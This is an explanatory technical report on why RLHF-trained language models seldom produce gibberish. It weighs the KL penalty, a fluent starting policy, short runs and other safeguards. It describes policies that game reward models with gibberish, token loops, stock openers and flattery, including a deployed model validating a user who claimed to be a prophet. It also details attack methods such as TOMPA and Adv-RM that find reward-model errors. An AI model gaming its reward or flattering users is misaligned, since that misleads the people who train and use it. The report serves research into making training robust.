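# Why RLHF rarely produces degenerate text: weighing the KL penalty against other safeguards

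## How RLHF works and what needs explaining

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give replies closer to what people prefer. People compare pairs of replies, a second neural network learns from those comparisons to score any reply, and further training pushes the language model towards replies that score well. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), the method first became popular through work in 2017 that used human preferences to train programs on simulated locomotion and Atari games, and developers later applied it to language models.

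The scoring network only approximates human judgement, and researchers can find gibberish that such networks score above good answers. Training that only raised the score should eventually lead a model to write such gibberish, yet released models seldom do. Several safeguards could explain this, and developers tend to use more than one at a time, so working out which ones matter requires some understanding of how RLHF works.

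### From next-word prediction to a reward model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. This makes it fluent but not useful. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, because the model was trained to capture the statistics of text while the user wants a question answered.

Supervised fine-tuning narrows the gap by imitation. Developers collect examples of good replies and train the model to reproduce them. RLHF starts from the resulting model, and researchers freeze a copy of it as the reference policy, written π0. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses actions. Here it is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over replies to a prompt. The model builds a reply one token at a time, and each choice depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. With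 a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size Chaudhari and colleagues give for the LLaMA models, there are about 10^450 possible replies of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are junk. Pretraining and imitation have already concentrated the policy's probability on the tiny fraction that reads as language.

Next come the comparisons. Developers sample two replies to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. The reward model, usually a language model whose output layer has been swapped for one that produces a single number, then learns scores that fit these choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

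P(person prefers A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

People should prefer a reply that scores 2 to one that scores 1 about 73% of the time, and a reply that scores −1 to one that scores 1 about 12% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −ln P(chosen reply preferred) over all the pairs.

Only differences between scores affect the reward model's fit, so a score has no meaning on its own. The comparisons also cover only the kinds of reply that people saw, so the data don't determine the score of a string unlike any of them. Chaudhari and colleagues list wrong scores on unfamiliar inputs among RLHF's basic limitations.

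### Optimising the policy

Training now runs in a loop. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of replies that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The two common algorithms differ mainly in how they define "expected". Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to estimate the score a reply should get, and it also discourages any single update from moving the policy far from its recent version. Instead of training an extra network, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of replies to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

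That division also gives an accepted reply a larger push when fewer replies in its group are accepted. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with groups of eight replies, using an LLM judge (a language model that marks answers right or wrong) in place of a reward model. Under their formula, each accepted reply gets a push of about 0.9 if the judge accepts four of the eight, and about 2.5 if it accepts only one. Honest attempts mostly fail on a hard prompt, so a junk reply that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only one rewarded in its group and get the larger push. Lyu and colleagues found that their policies learned to exploit the judge only on hard prompts.

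Both algorithms can reinforce only what the policy samples. A string that the reward model would score very highly has no effect on training until the policy generates it.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over replies has moved from the reference policy's. For each possible reply y, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probability, then average over replies that the new policy writes:

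KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π0(y) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose only two replies are possible, and the reference policy gives the first 90% and the second 10%. Training shifts this to 70% and 30%. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or −0.176 + 0.330, which is about 0.15 nats. It would be zero if training had not changed the probabilities.

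Now suppose the second reply is a gibberish string to which the reference policy gives a probability of one in a million, and training again raises that probability to 30%. The divergence is about 3.5 nats, some 23 times as much, because the ratio inside the logarithm is now 300,000 rather than 3. To discourage changes like this, many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, equal to the divergence times a coefficient λ. They also monitor the divergence itself. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that a very large value can be a sign of a bug or a broken model.

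### Overoptimisation

Training a policy to score higher on an imperfect reward model helps at first and then does harm, a failure called overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as training prompts, but the scores no longer track what people want.

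Measuring the effect directly would mean asking people to judge replies at every point along many training runs, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They optimised policies against each proxy and tracked both scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

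For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gold reward. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence,

R(d) = d (α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants that depend on such things as the size of the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), so a smaller β, which larger proxies have, postpones the decline and raises the peak. More comparison data helped too, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Gao and colleagues caution that the formula probably breaks down very close to the starting point.

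Gao and colleagues found that gold reward fell as proxy reward rose, rather than levelling off. Random noise in the proxy would not cause this if the noise were independent of the gold score and both followed a bell curve. Some of a reply's high proxy score would then be luck, but gold reward would still rise with proxy reward, only more slowly. If the gold score and the noise varied equally, half of any gain in proxy reward would be real. So either the noise follows some other distribution, or the proxy makes systematic mistakes that the policy can find, for instance on replies unlike those the proxy was trained on.

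A falling gold reward is not enough to determine what the replies look like. The gold model is also a neural network with blind spots, and its score can drop while every reply remains readable.

### Gibberish and flattery are different problems

A policy can get undeserved reward with degenerate text, which any reader sees is broken, such as random characters, an endlessly repeated phrase, or a lone bracket where an answer should be. It can also get undeserved reward with plausible-looking exploits, which are fluent replies that are no better than before. Lambert gives repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score as an example of degenerate text, and wordy, confident-sounding answers as an example of plausible-looking exploits.

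Fluent exploits are common, including in products. Lambert cites the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the model validated a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, which OpenAI attributes to training incentives.

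This report needs to explain only why degenerate text is rare, but the explanation must also fit the cases where models exploit the reward with fluent text, such as flattery. These cases show that reward models still have flaws to exploit, and that whatever keeps gibberish out of released models does not keep out flattery.

Some broken text has nothing to do with reward. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a misconfiguration on some of the company's servers in August 2025 that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some of Claude's answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The fault was in the software that served the model, so it isn't evidence about RLHF.

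In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) measured repetition loops by giving 16 open models short prompts with no topic and no chat template, the formatting that normally marks who is speaking. They counted a reply as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and filled at least 5% of the output. By this test, 1.9% of the DeepSeek models' outputs and 10.3% of the Qwen models' outputs were degenerate. These rates are high, but ordinary users never encounter these conditions. The results show that post-trained models can still easily produce loops, but not that a reward model ever rewarded one.

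### How rare is it?

No lab seems to have published how often its released models produce degenerate text. The closest figure is for a single bug that was making Gemini get stuck in loops in August 2025. Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders* reports that a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica the bug affected "less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic". The company did not give the cause. Otherwise, the belief that degenerate text is rare is based on everyday experience and a few research measurements.

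The most direct of these comes from Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which studies deception. They used a detector that reads a model's internal activations to decide which replies to send to an expensive, careful labeller. They tested this by running the whole RLHF pipeline many times, on Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 billion to 32 billion. Each run went through supervised fine-tuning, simulated Bradley-Terry preferences, a reward model, and then a variant of GRPO.

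They also checked whether the trained policies had learned to game the reward. GPT-4o scored batches of replies from 0 to 1, separately for token-level artifacts (odd punctuation, repeated tokens or nonsense) and for stylistic regularities such as stock openings. In the Llama models, artifacts were rare, but the judge found formulaic replies that opened with "Certainly" and closed by offering more information. Nearly all replies from the smallest Qwen model began with "Unfortunately", often followed by "I must inform you". Many of these replies were truthful, so the opening seems to have raised the reward regardless of content.

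The published figure averages the style and artifact scores, so a model can score above zero without producing artifacts. The 1-billion-parameter Llama got 0.25 overall, which could come from a style score of 0.5 and an artifact score of zero, and the judge reported "no significant token-level artifacts" for that model. The smallest Qwen model got 0.30 and did show a few, including a reply that ended, for no reason, with "The rest proceeds as usual." Scores mostly stayed below 0.35 and tended to fall as models grew, though less consistently for Qwen.

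This is decent evidence that an ordinary RLHF run yields fluent text, with two reservations. First, the evaluation set had only 200 prompts, so it could easily have missed a fault that occurs in well under one reply in a hundred. Second, the runs used several safeguards, and we can't tell from the result which of them were needed. Hollinsworth and colleagues continuously adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence at 0.15, a target they chose partly to avoid reward hacking. Taken literally, as a divergence between distributions over whole replies, 0.15 corresponds to the shift from 90/10 to 70/30 in the example above. The policies also started from a fine-tuned model and trained for only half a pass through the data.

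Lyu and colleagues measured how often a model produces degenerate replies before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct eight times on each of 21,845 mathematics problems and searched the replies for 14 patterns known to fool LLM judges, including gibberish and a lone "{". They found 19 in 174,760 replies, roughly one in 9,200. They then trained the model without a KL penalty for 300 steps against a judge with known weaknesses, and it produced five such replies in 76,800. Such replies were therefore rare in this model before training and remained rare over the 300 steps, but the model was small, the task was narrow, and the detectors could find only the patterns on their list.

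Reinforcement learning can produce degenerate text. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a run that collapsed until the policy wrote little besides openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". No reader would take these for an answer, but the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept marking them as correct. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the precautions the company Zyphra took when training a reasoning model. During reinforcement learning, Zyphra tracked repetition and the share of rare tokens in each batch, and it cancelled the reward of any reply that was too repetitive, even when the final answer was correct. In both cases the reward came from checking answers, and neither run used a reward model trained on human preferences in the ordinary way. Still, the clean output of released models doesn't prove that training never goes wrong, because users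 see only the runs that survived.

### Six candidate explanations

Researchers and developers have offered six accounts of why the gibberish stays away:

- The policy starts out as a fluent writer, so it almost never samples gibberish and training has nothing to reinforce.
- The KL penalty makes any reply that the reference policy finds very improbable cost more than it earns.
- Training runs are short, and they stop before the policy has moved far enough to reach the reward model's worst errors.
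- In iterated RLHF, developers retrain the reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's output, so people get the chance to mark new kinds of junk down.
- A reward-model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, and a string that fools one of them is less likely to fool the others.
- People compare saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and do not release the broken ones.

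It matters which of these safeguards keeps the text readable, because a KL penalty holds the policy back from better replies as well as worse ones. A developer who wants more capability therefore has a reason to weaken it, and Lyu and colleagues ran all their training without one. Weakening the penalty is dangerous if it kept the text readable. If the fluent starting point was enough, the penalty may limit improvement for little benefit, at least until runs become long enough to carry the policy far from where it began.

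Retraining on fresh comparisons and choosing checkpoints by hand depend on human attention instead, which is slow and expensive. That is why Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a gold model. Hollinsworth and colleagues observe that preference learning is a shrinking share of post-training, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the final answer, is a growing one. Gibberish is about the easiest fault for a human labeller to spot, but labellers can only mark down the replies they are paid to read.

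## Gibberish that reward models prefer, and why training rarely samples it

Researchers have trained language models to find gibberish that reward models score above good answers, using the same kind of reinforcement learning as ordinary RLHF. Since the algorithm can find gibberish when set up to do so, something about ordinary training must keep it from doing the same. One possible reason is that the policy starts out fluent.

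### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

In ordinary RLHF, software converts the policy's tokens into text and then splits that text into the reward model's tokens. The two models may have different vocabularies, so token number 5,000 can be part of one word for the policy and an unrelated fragment for the reward model. *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack, or TOMPA, which skips the conversion and passes the policy's token numbers straight to the reward model. The reward model will then receive a jumble even if the policy writes an ordinary paragraph.

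The rest resembles a normal run. The policy writes eight replies to a prompt, the reward model scores the eight jumbles, and GRPO raises the probability of the replies whose jumbles scored best. The attack needs only these scores, not access to the reward model's internals. Zhang and colleagues started from ordinary instruction-tuned models of 8 billion parameters and used 10,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. They trained for about 1,500 steps, with replies of up to 2,048 tokens and a learning rate of 10^-6, which they call standard, so the result doesn't depend on aggressive training. The GRPO formula in the paper includes a KL penalty, but any penalty in force was too weak to stop what followed.

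The attacks targeted two reward models, which ranked first and sixth on the RewardBench2 benchmark. The table gives average scores. The starting scores are approximate and come from the training prompts, while the others come from 100 separate test prompts.

| Reward model | GPT-5's answers | Random tokens | Policy before training | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | +17.48 | −3.42 | about −17 | +33.64 |
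| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | +8.12 | −7.94 | about −15 | +16.86 |

Under both reward models, 98% of the trained policy's replies scored higher than GPT-5's, but they were gibberish when decoded with the reward model's vocabulary. The replies for the Qwen reward model mixed repeated Chinese phrases, short Arabic words and bits of code such as "assertNotNull". Those for the Llama reward model were mostly reserved tokens, which are set aside for special purposes, along with broken fragments of text.

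The low scores for random tokens show that these reward models give high scores only to particular nonsense, and sometimes only when it is long. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the trained policy's replies, both reward models gave low or negative scores to anything under about 1,024 tokens. The Llama model gave roughly +7 at 1,792 tokens and more than +30 at 2,048, the length used in training.

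The attack shows that the reward model has extreme errors, but not that text input can trigger them. A sequence that scores +33 as raw token numbers may change when converted to text and back, in which case no policy could submit it through the normal pipeline. The reserved tokens are especially suspect because the attack itself may have introduced many of them. The attacking policy had a larger vocabulary than the Llama reward model, and Zhang and colleagues replaced any token number beyond the end of the smaller vocabulary with the last valid one, where Llama 3.1 keeps reserved tokens.

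### Attacks that stay closer to language

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, kept the normal conversion to text. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write replies that one reward model scores high and another scores low, on the premise that a high score is more likely to be a mistake when a second, separately trained model gives a much lower one.

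If the target model scores a reply above the starting policy's average for that prompt, the attacker's reward is the target's score minus w times the second model's score, where w is between 8 and 12. Otherwise, the reward is the target's score minus a constant large enough to make this reward always lower than in the first case. With w set to 10, a reply that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21, while a reply that scores 1 on both gets −9. The attacker therefore gains most by finding replies that the second model scores very low but the target still scores above the starting policy's average.

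Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models, each time with an attacker that started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted an attack as successful if the target model preferred the attacker's reply to an ordinary one and a judge preferred the ordinary one. With people judging about 50 pairs per method, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% against NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% against NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model, so larger models had exploitable errors too.

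The errors differed from model to model. Skywork's model gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, the 340-billion-parameter model to replies with no punctuation, and the 70-billion-parameter model to long replies with a patch of nonsense in the middle. The last kind counts as degenerate text, so the attacker could produce gibberish through the normal pipeline, although its output mostly stayed close to language.

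Bukharin and colleagues also ran a comparison that TOMPA lacks. They trained ordinary policies against the same reward models without rewarding disagreement, for 240 steps, three times the number that gave the best results. People judged only 18% to 24% of those attempts successful. A stricter test, in a simulated setting where a gold reward model replaced people, required the reply to fall in the bottom 5% of ordinary replies. Adv-RM passed on every test prompt, while the over-trained policy passed on 1.3%. Bukharin and colleagues report that the over-trained policy often wrote good replies with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

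The attacker's success depended heavily on the design of its reward. In the simulated setting, its success rate on the training prompts was 93%. Giving the two reward models equal weight cut that to 16%, and removing the requirement that the target reward model score the text highly cut it to zero. This fits the view that ordinary reward-seeking doesn't readily lead to broken text. It doesn't show that the starting point is responsible, because the over-trained policies may have been trained with a KL penalty, which is part of the standard RLHF objective that Bukharin and colleagues describe.

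Retraining the reward model can remove the exploits this attacker finds. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacker's replies to the comparison data, each marked as worse than an ordinary reply, and trained a new reward model from scratch. This resembles retraining on fresh samples, except that an attacker supplies them. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, although their best performance rose only slightly in the simulated setting. The process took about three times as much computing as standard RLHF. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss junk that both reward models score highly, because the attacker isn't rewarded for producing it.

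### Why ordinary training misses the exploits

Reinforcement learning of this kind changes the policy by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the network would raise the average reward fastest. For one prompt it is

gradient = Σ π(y) A(y) ∇ ln π(y),

where the sum runs over all possible replies y, A(y) says how much better than expected the reply scored, and ∇ ln π(y) is the direction that makes that reply more likely. The factor π(y) means that a reply's influence shrinks with its probability. Nobody can add up 10^450 terms, so the algorithm estimates the sum from the replies the policy happens to write, which is why unsampled strings have no effect on training.

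Some exploits are so improbable that no training run could sample them. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched directly for token strings that the 7-billion-parameter reward model Starling would score highly. Their best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for text from the chat model Llama 2. The natural log of the string's probability under Llama 2 was about −1,340, or odds of about one in 10^582. The string was 133 tokens long, so its log-probability averaged about −10 per token, barely above the −10.4 for tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000.

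TOMPA's policies generated about 800,000 replies over a run. A string with a one-in-a-million probability would have a fair chance of appearing among them, but the string that Kwa and colleagues found would not appear in any feasible number of replies.

Sampling a high-scoring gibberish string once wouldn't have much effect in GRPO either. In a group of eight, the largest push a reply can get is about 2.5, which is what a lone accepted reply gets. A gibberish string that scored 1,000 against seven equal replies would get the same push as one that scored slightly above them. The model would have to sample the string repeatedly for it to take over.

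Direct search and reinforcement learning can find different faults in the same reward model. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried both on process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution rather than the whole reply. They first used the reward model's own gradients to choose 100 tokens to add to flawed solutions. Against Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, these tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on the eight solutions used in the search. The same tokens raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions to problems from another year. They were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and did not form an argument.

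Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against the same reward model. Its score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while its accuracy never passed 4%, so it was exploiting the reward model. Its solutions were wrong, but they were elaborate and fluent rather than gibberish. When the researchers paraphrased its solutions to new problems without changing the content, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy averaged 0.25, so they concluded that style accounted for 43% of the gain.

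Direct search failed on the other reward model in the comparison, from Qwen, and lowered its score. GRPO reached a perfect score within 100 steps by writing a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reward model looks for the first mistake, and a reply that makes no claims contains none. The search couldn't find that reply because it could only insert tokens into an existing wrong solution, while the policy could drop the solution. Reinforcement learning can therefore find exploits that direct search misses, because it samples replies the policy is already likely to write, including empty opening sentences like this one.

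The same pattern appears in more ordinary RLHF. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF's typical failures as redundancy, excessive caution and copying the surface style of good answers without their substance. A fine-tuned model occasionally does all of these without being rewarded for it.

### How much the starting point can explain

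TOMPA comes closest to an experiment that removes the fluent starting point. It keeps the pretrained policy and the optimiser, but changes the policy's ordinary writing so that every reply reaches the reward model as gibberish. Within 1,500 steps, the optimiser finds gibberish with a very high score. This shows that GRPO is strong enough, and the learning rate high enough, to exploit such errors in the reward model. It also supports the view that ordinary runs miss these errors because the policy doesn't write anything like the text that triggers them.

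The mapping changes the policy's incentives as well as what it samples. In ordinary RLHF, a policy can raise its score in many fluent ways, such as answering the question more fully, and these compete with gibberish. Under TOMPA, good answers also reach the reward model as jumbles, so finding better gibberish is almost the only way to raise the score. An ordinary policy also starts with replies that score reasonably well, and if it drifts towards random tokens, its score will usually drop long before it finds a high-scoring pattern. TOMPA's policies started with scores even lower than those of random tokens, so moving towards random tokens would not have lowered them.

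Zhang and colleagues did not train the same policy against the same reward model without the mapping, which would have shown how long a fluent policy stays fluent with everything else held fixed. Part of the protection may come from the reward model, through that drop in score, rather than from the policy rarely producing gibberish.

Rarity also protects only against long, strange strings. Short junk can turn up by chance, like the lone brackets and similar replies that Lyu and colleagues found about once in 9,200 samples. Training could have reinforced those replies if they had appeared on the right prompts. The run that collapsed into openers such as "Solution" didn't depend on a rare sample, because language models write such openers all the time. Preventing exploits like these requires a reward model that gives them low scores, or some other safeguard.

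A policy also doesn't need to sample a whole exploit at once. It might add one odd word, get slightly more reward, and then add another. As its distribution shifts, strings it would almost never have sampled before become likely. The patch of nonsense that NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model rewarded suggests that partly broken text can score well, so for some reward models, text may be able to change gradually from fluent to gibberish without the reward ever dropping.

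*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how far RLVR moves a policy from its starting point. The paper measured how predictable a trained model's solutions were to its base model, and found that they fell within the more predictable part of the range of the base model's own solutions. Training had mostly made already likely solutions more likely. This test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

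In their runs without the KL penalty, the share of training problems that the policy solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell, so the policy had narrowed its range. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Invisible Leash* that, overall, more benchmark questions lost a verified solution after training than gained one.

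Yue and colleagues also note that base models often write nonsense when given a problem without worked examples, which shows that pretraining alone doesn't guarantee clean samples. This matters little in RLVR, because a program checks the answer and nonsense gets no reward. These studies are good evidence that reinforcement learning tends to produce replies the policy could already write, but they are weaker evidence about gibberish because they never rewarded it.

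However, *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which trains models on mathematics without giving them the correct answers, tracked 3,795 problems that the starting model had failed on all eight of its first attempts. By the end of training, the model had solved about 65% of them at least once.

The figure in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) is cumulative, so some of the rise comes from repeated attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, so the model could probably have solved many of these problems from the start, given enough attempts. But the average success rate on these problems also rose, to about 49%. Practice on some problems evidently made solutions to others more likely, and the same process could make an exploit more likely. This explanation therefore depends heavily on how far a policy drifts over a long training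 run.

### How this differs from the KL penalty

Starting from a fluent model limits what the policy explores, while the KL penalty changes which policy is best. Without the penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring string for each prompt, which TOMPA suggests could easily be gibberish. A fluent starting point only makes that string hard to find. With the penalty, the best policy weighs each reply's reward against its improbability under the reference policy, so even an optimiser that could find every exploit might avoid gibberish.

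If gibberish is rare because training starts from a model that seldom produces it, that protection should weaken as developers train for longer, sample more replies or use methods that explore more widely. Protection that comes from the KL penalty should instead survive extra exploration but fail fairly soon after developers remove the penalty.

The KL penalty also limits what the policy samples, because it keeps the policy near its starting point. Miao and colleagues criticise KL penalties for restricting exploration in this way. The penalty and the low chance of sampling gibberish both rely on pretraining. The penalty for gibberish is large only because the reference policy gives it a tiny probability. If the reference policy regularly wrote a particular kind of junk, that junk would be easy to sample and the penalty for it would be small.

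Running TOMPA at several values of λ would help separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of rarely sampling gibberish. The mapping leaves the penalty intact, because the KL divergence depends on the policy's own tokens and not on what the reward model receives. The policy would still sample jumbled text from the first step, so any remaining protection would have to come from the penalty.

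## The KL penalty

The KL penalty lowers the reward for replies that the reference policy would rarely produce. If the penalty is strong enough, it outweighs any high score the reward model gives to gibberish, so training doesn't favor gibberish even when the policy produces it. Whether the penalty is strong enough depends on its coefficient λ, the size of the reward model's errors and how improbable the gibberish is under the reference policy.

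### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, training with the penalty tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π0(y) ),

where r(y) is the reward model's score for reply y and both sums run over all possible replies. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. In practice, developers subtract λ ln(π(y)/π0(y)) from the score of each reply the policy samples, which comes to the same thing on average.

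The policy that maximises J is

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + λ ln Z. When we put that into J, the π0 terms cancel and leave

J(π) = λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so J is highest at π*.

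Comparing two replies, a and b, removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = ( π0(a)/π0(b) ) × exp( (r(a) − r(b))/λ ).

Suppose the reference policy writes one reply 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and λ is 1. The second reply needs a reward advantage of about 1.35 to reach 30%. A gibberish string with a reference probability of one in a million would need an advantage of about 13 to reach the same 30%. In general, one point of reward offsets 1/λ nats of improbability, so gibberish needs less reward to become likely when λ is small.

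Training may stop well short of this optimum. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues measured the gap in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, using a test where they knew the reward function. They estimated the best policy's reward by sampling many replies from the reference policy and reweighting them by the exponential factor. After training on two million replies, as in their main experiments, their policies still earned clearly less than the best policy with the same divergence. Further training closed most of the gap.

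### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as updating a belief on evidence. The reference policy is the prior, or starting belief. The factor exp(r/λ) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the belief that results from combining them.

On this view, λ sets the weight of the evidence. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reply that scores one point higher than another has e to 1 odds of winning a comparison between them. With λ at 1, the update multiplies the prior odds by e. With λ at 0.05, it multiplies them by e^20, as if 20 independent raters had all given the same verdict. This setting also multiplies any error in the reward model's scores by 20.

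Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy writes only top-scoring replies, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They show that this would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration. They also cite earlier studies in which maximising reward made language models less fluent and less varied in tasks such as translation, dialogue and code generation.

A collapsed policy gives the highest-scoring reply every time, so it writes gibberish only if the reward model gives gibberish the highest score. If the highest-scoring reply is a good answer, the policy repeats that answer.

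Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty accounts for the success of RLHF. They reason that reinforcement learning degenerates without it, while other methods that move a model towards a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. The optimal policy without the penalty is degenerate, but real runs may stop long before they reach it, and some RLVR runs have stayed readable with no penalty. Korbak and colleagues also take the reward model as given, as they acknowledge. Bayesian updating on bad evidence gives a bad posterior, so the formula can't guarantee readable text if the reward model's errors are large enough.

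### How much gibberish costs

Suppose an ordinary reply and a gibberish reply are each 200 tokens long, and their log-probabilities under the reference policy average −1 and −10 nats per token. The gibberish average is about the same as that of the string Kwa and colleagues found by direct search. The total log-probabilities are −200 and −2,000 nats, a difference of 1,800, so the gibberish is more probable than the ordinary reply under π* only if its reward advantage divided by λ is more than 1,800.

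On one reward model, TOMPA's gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by about 16.2 points, so the break-even λ is 16.2/1,800, or about 0.009. At λ = 0.01, the advantage equals 1,620 nats, and the best policy favors the ordinary reply by a factor of about e^180. Halving λ to 0.005 doubles the advantage to 3,240 nats, and the best policy then favors the gibberish by a far larger factor.

The break-even coefficient depends heavily on the assumptions. Most models write worse answers than GPT-5, and if the ordinary reply scored ten points lower, the gibberish's advantage would be 26.2 points and the break-even about 0.0146. The gibberish would still lose at 0.02, but it would now win at 0.01. But TOMPA's gibberish needed roughly 2,000 tokens to score so well. If both replies were 2,048 tokens long, the gibberish would be about 18,400 nats less probable than the ordinary reply, and the break-even for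 the original 16.2-point advantage would fall to about 0.0009.

These figures show only how sensitive the outcome is to λ, because reward models have no common scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. The reward model that TOMPA attacked gave GPT-5 an average of 17.48, while Starling's average for ordinary text was 0.33, so the same λ could constrain the policy tightly with one reward model and loosely with another.

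The calculation also compares only two strings. Together, the many ordinary replies hold nearly all of the reference policy's probability, so gibberish has to make up the full 2,000 nats to displace them.

Token loops incur a much smaller KL penalty than random-looking gibberish. After a phrase has repeated a few times, a language model predicts another repeat with high confidence, so each further token adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. Suppose the first ten tokens of a loop add 10 nats each and the other 190 add 0.1 each. The whole reply then adds 119 nats, less than the single ordinary reply in the example. At λ = 0.05, a reward advantage of about 6 would be enough for this loop to displace all the ordinary replies, compared with 100 for the gibberish. The penalty therefore protects well against random tokens but poorly against repetition, unless the reward model gives loops a low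 score.

The penalty doesn't remove faults that the reference policy already has either. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives some probability to every reply the reference policy might write. If the reference policy writes a particular junk reply once in 9,200 replies, and the reward model scores it as highly as the trained policy's typical reply, this policy will write it at least as often. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes how, with any KL penalty, a policy near the optimum has to give up some penalised reward to make bad outputs rarer. One of the paper's experiments includes a penalty it doesn't need, because developers commonly use one to stabilise training and preserve fluency.

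### Removing the penalty

Most of the direct evidence dates from 2019 to 2023 and comes from models much smaller than today's leading ones. Ziegler and colleagues ran the clearest test, training GPT-2 models to continue passages from books. In one experiment, the models wrote 24-token continuations, and the reward came from a small classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews.

Without the penalty, the policy wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" after all three passages the paper shows. The classifier rated such output as 99.97% likely to be positive. With the penalty, the same method produced readable, cheerful sentences.

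Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many replies, whether or not the reference policy would write them. The output was more varied but still gibberish, so the penalty's comparison with a fluent model seems to have kept the text readable.

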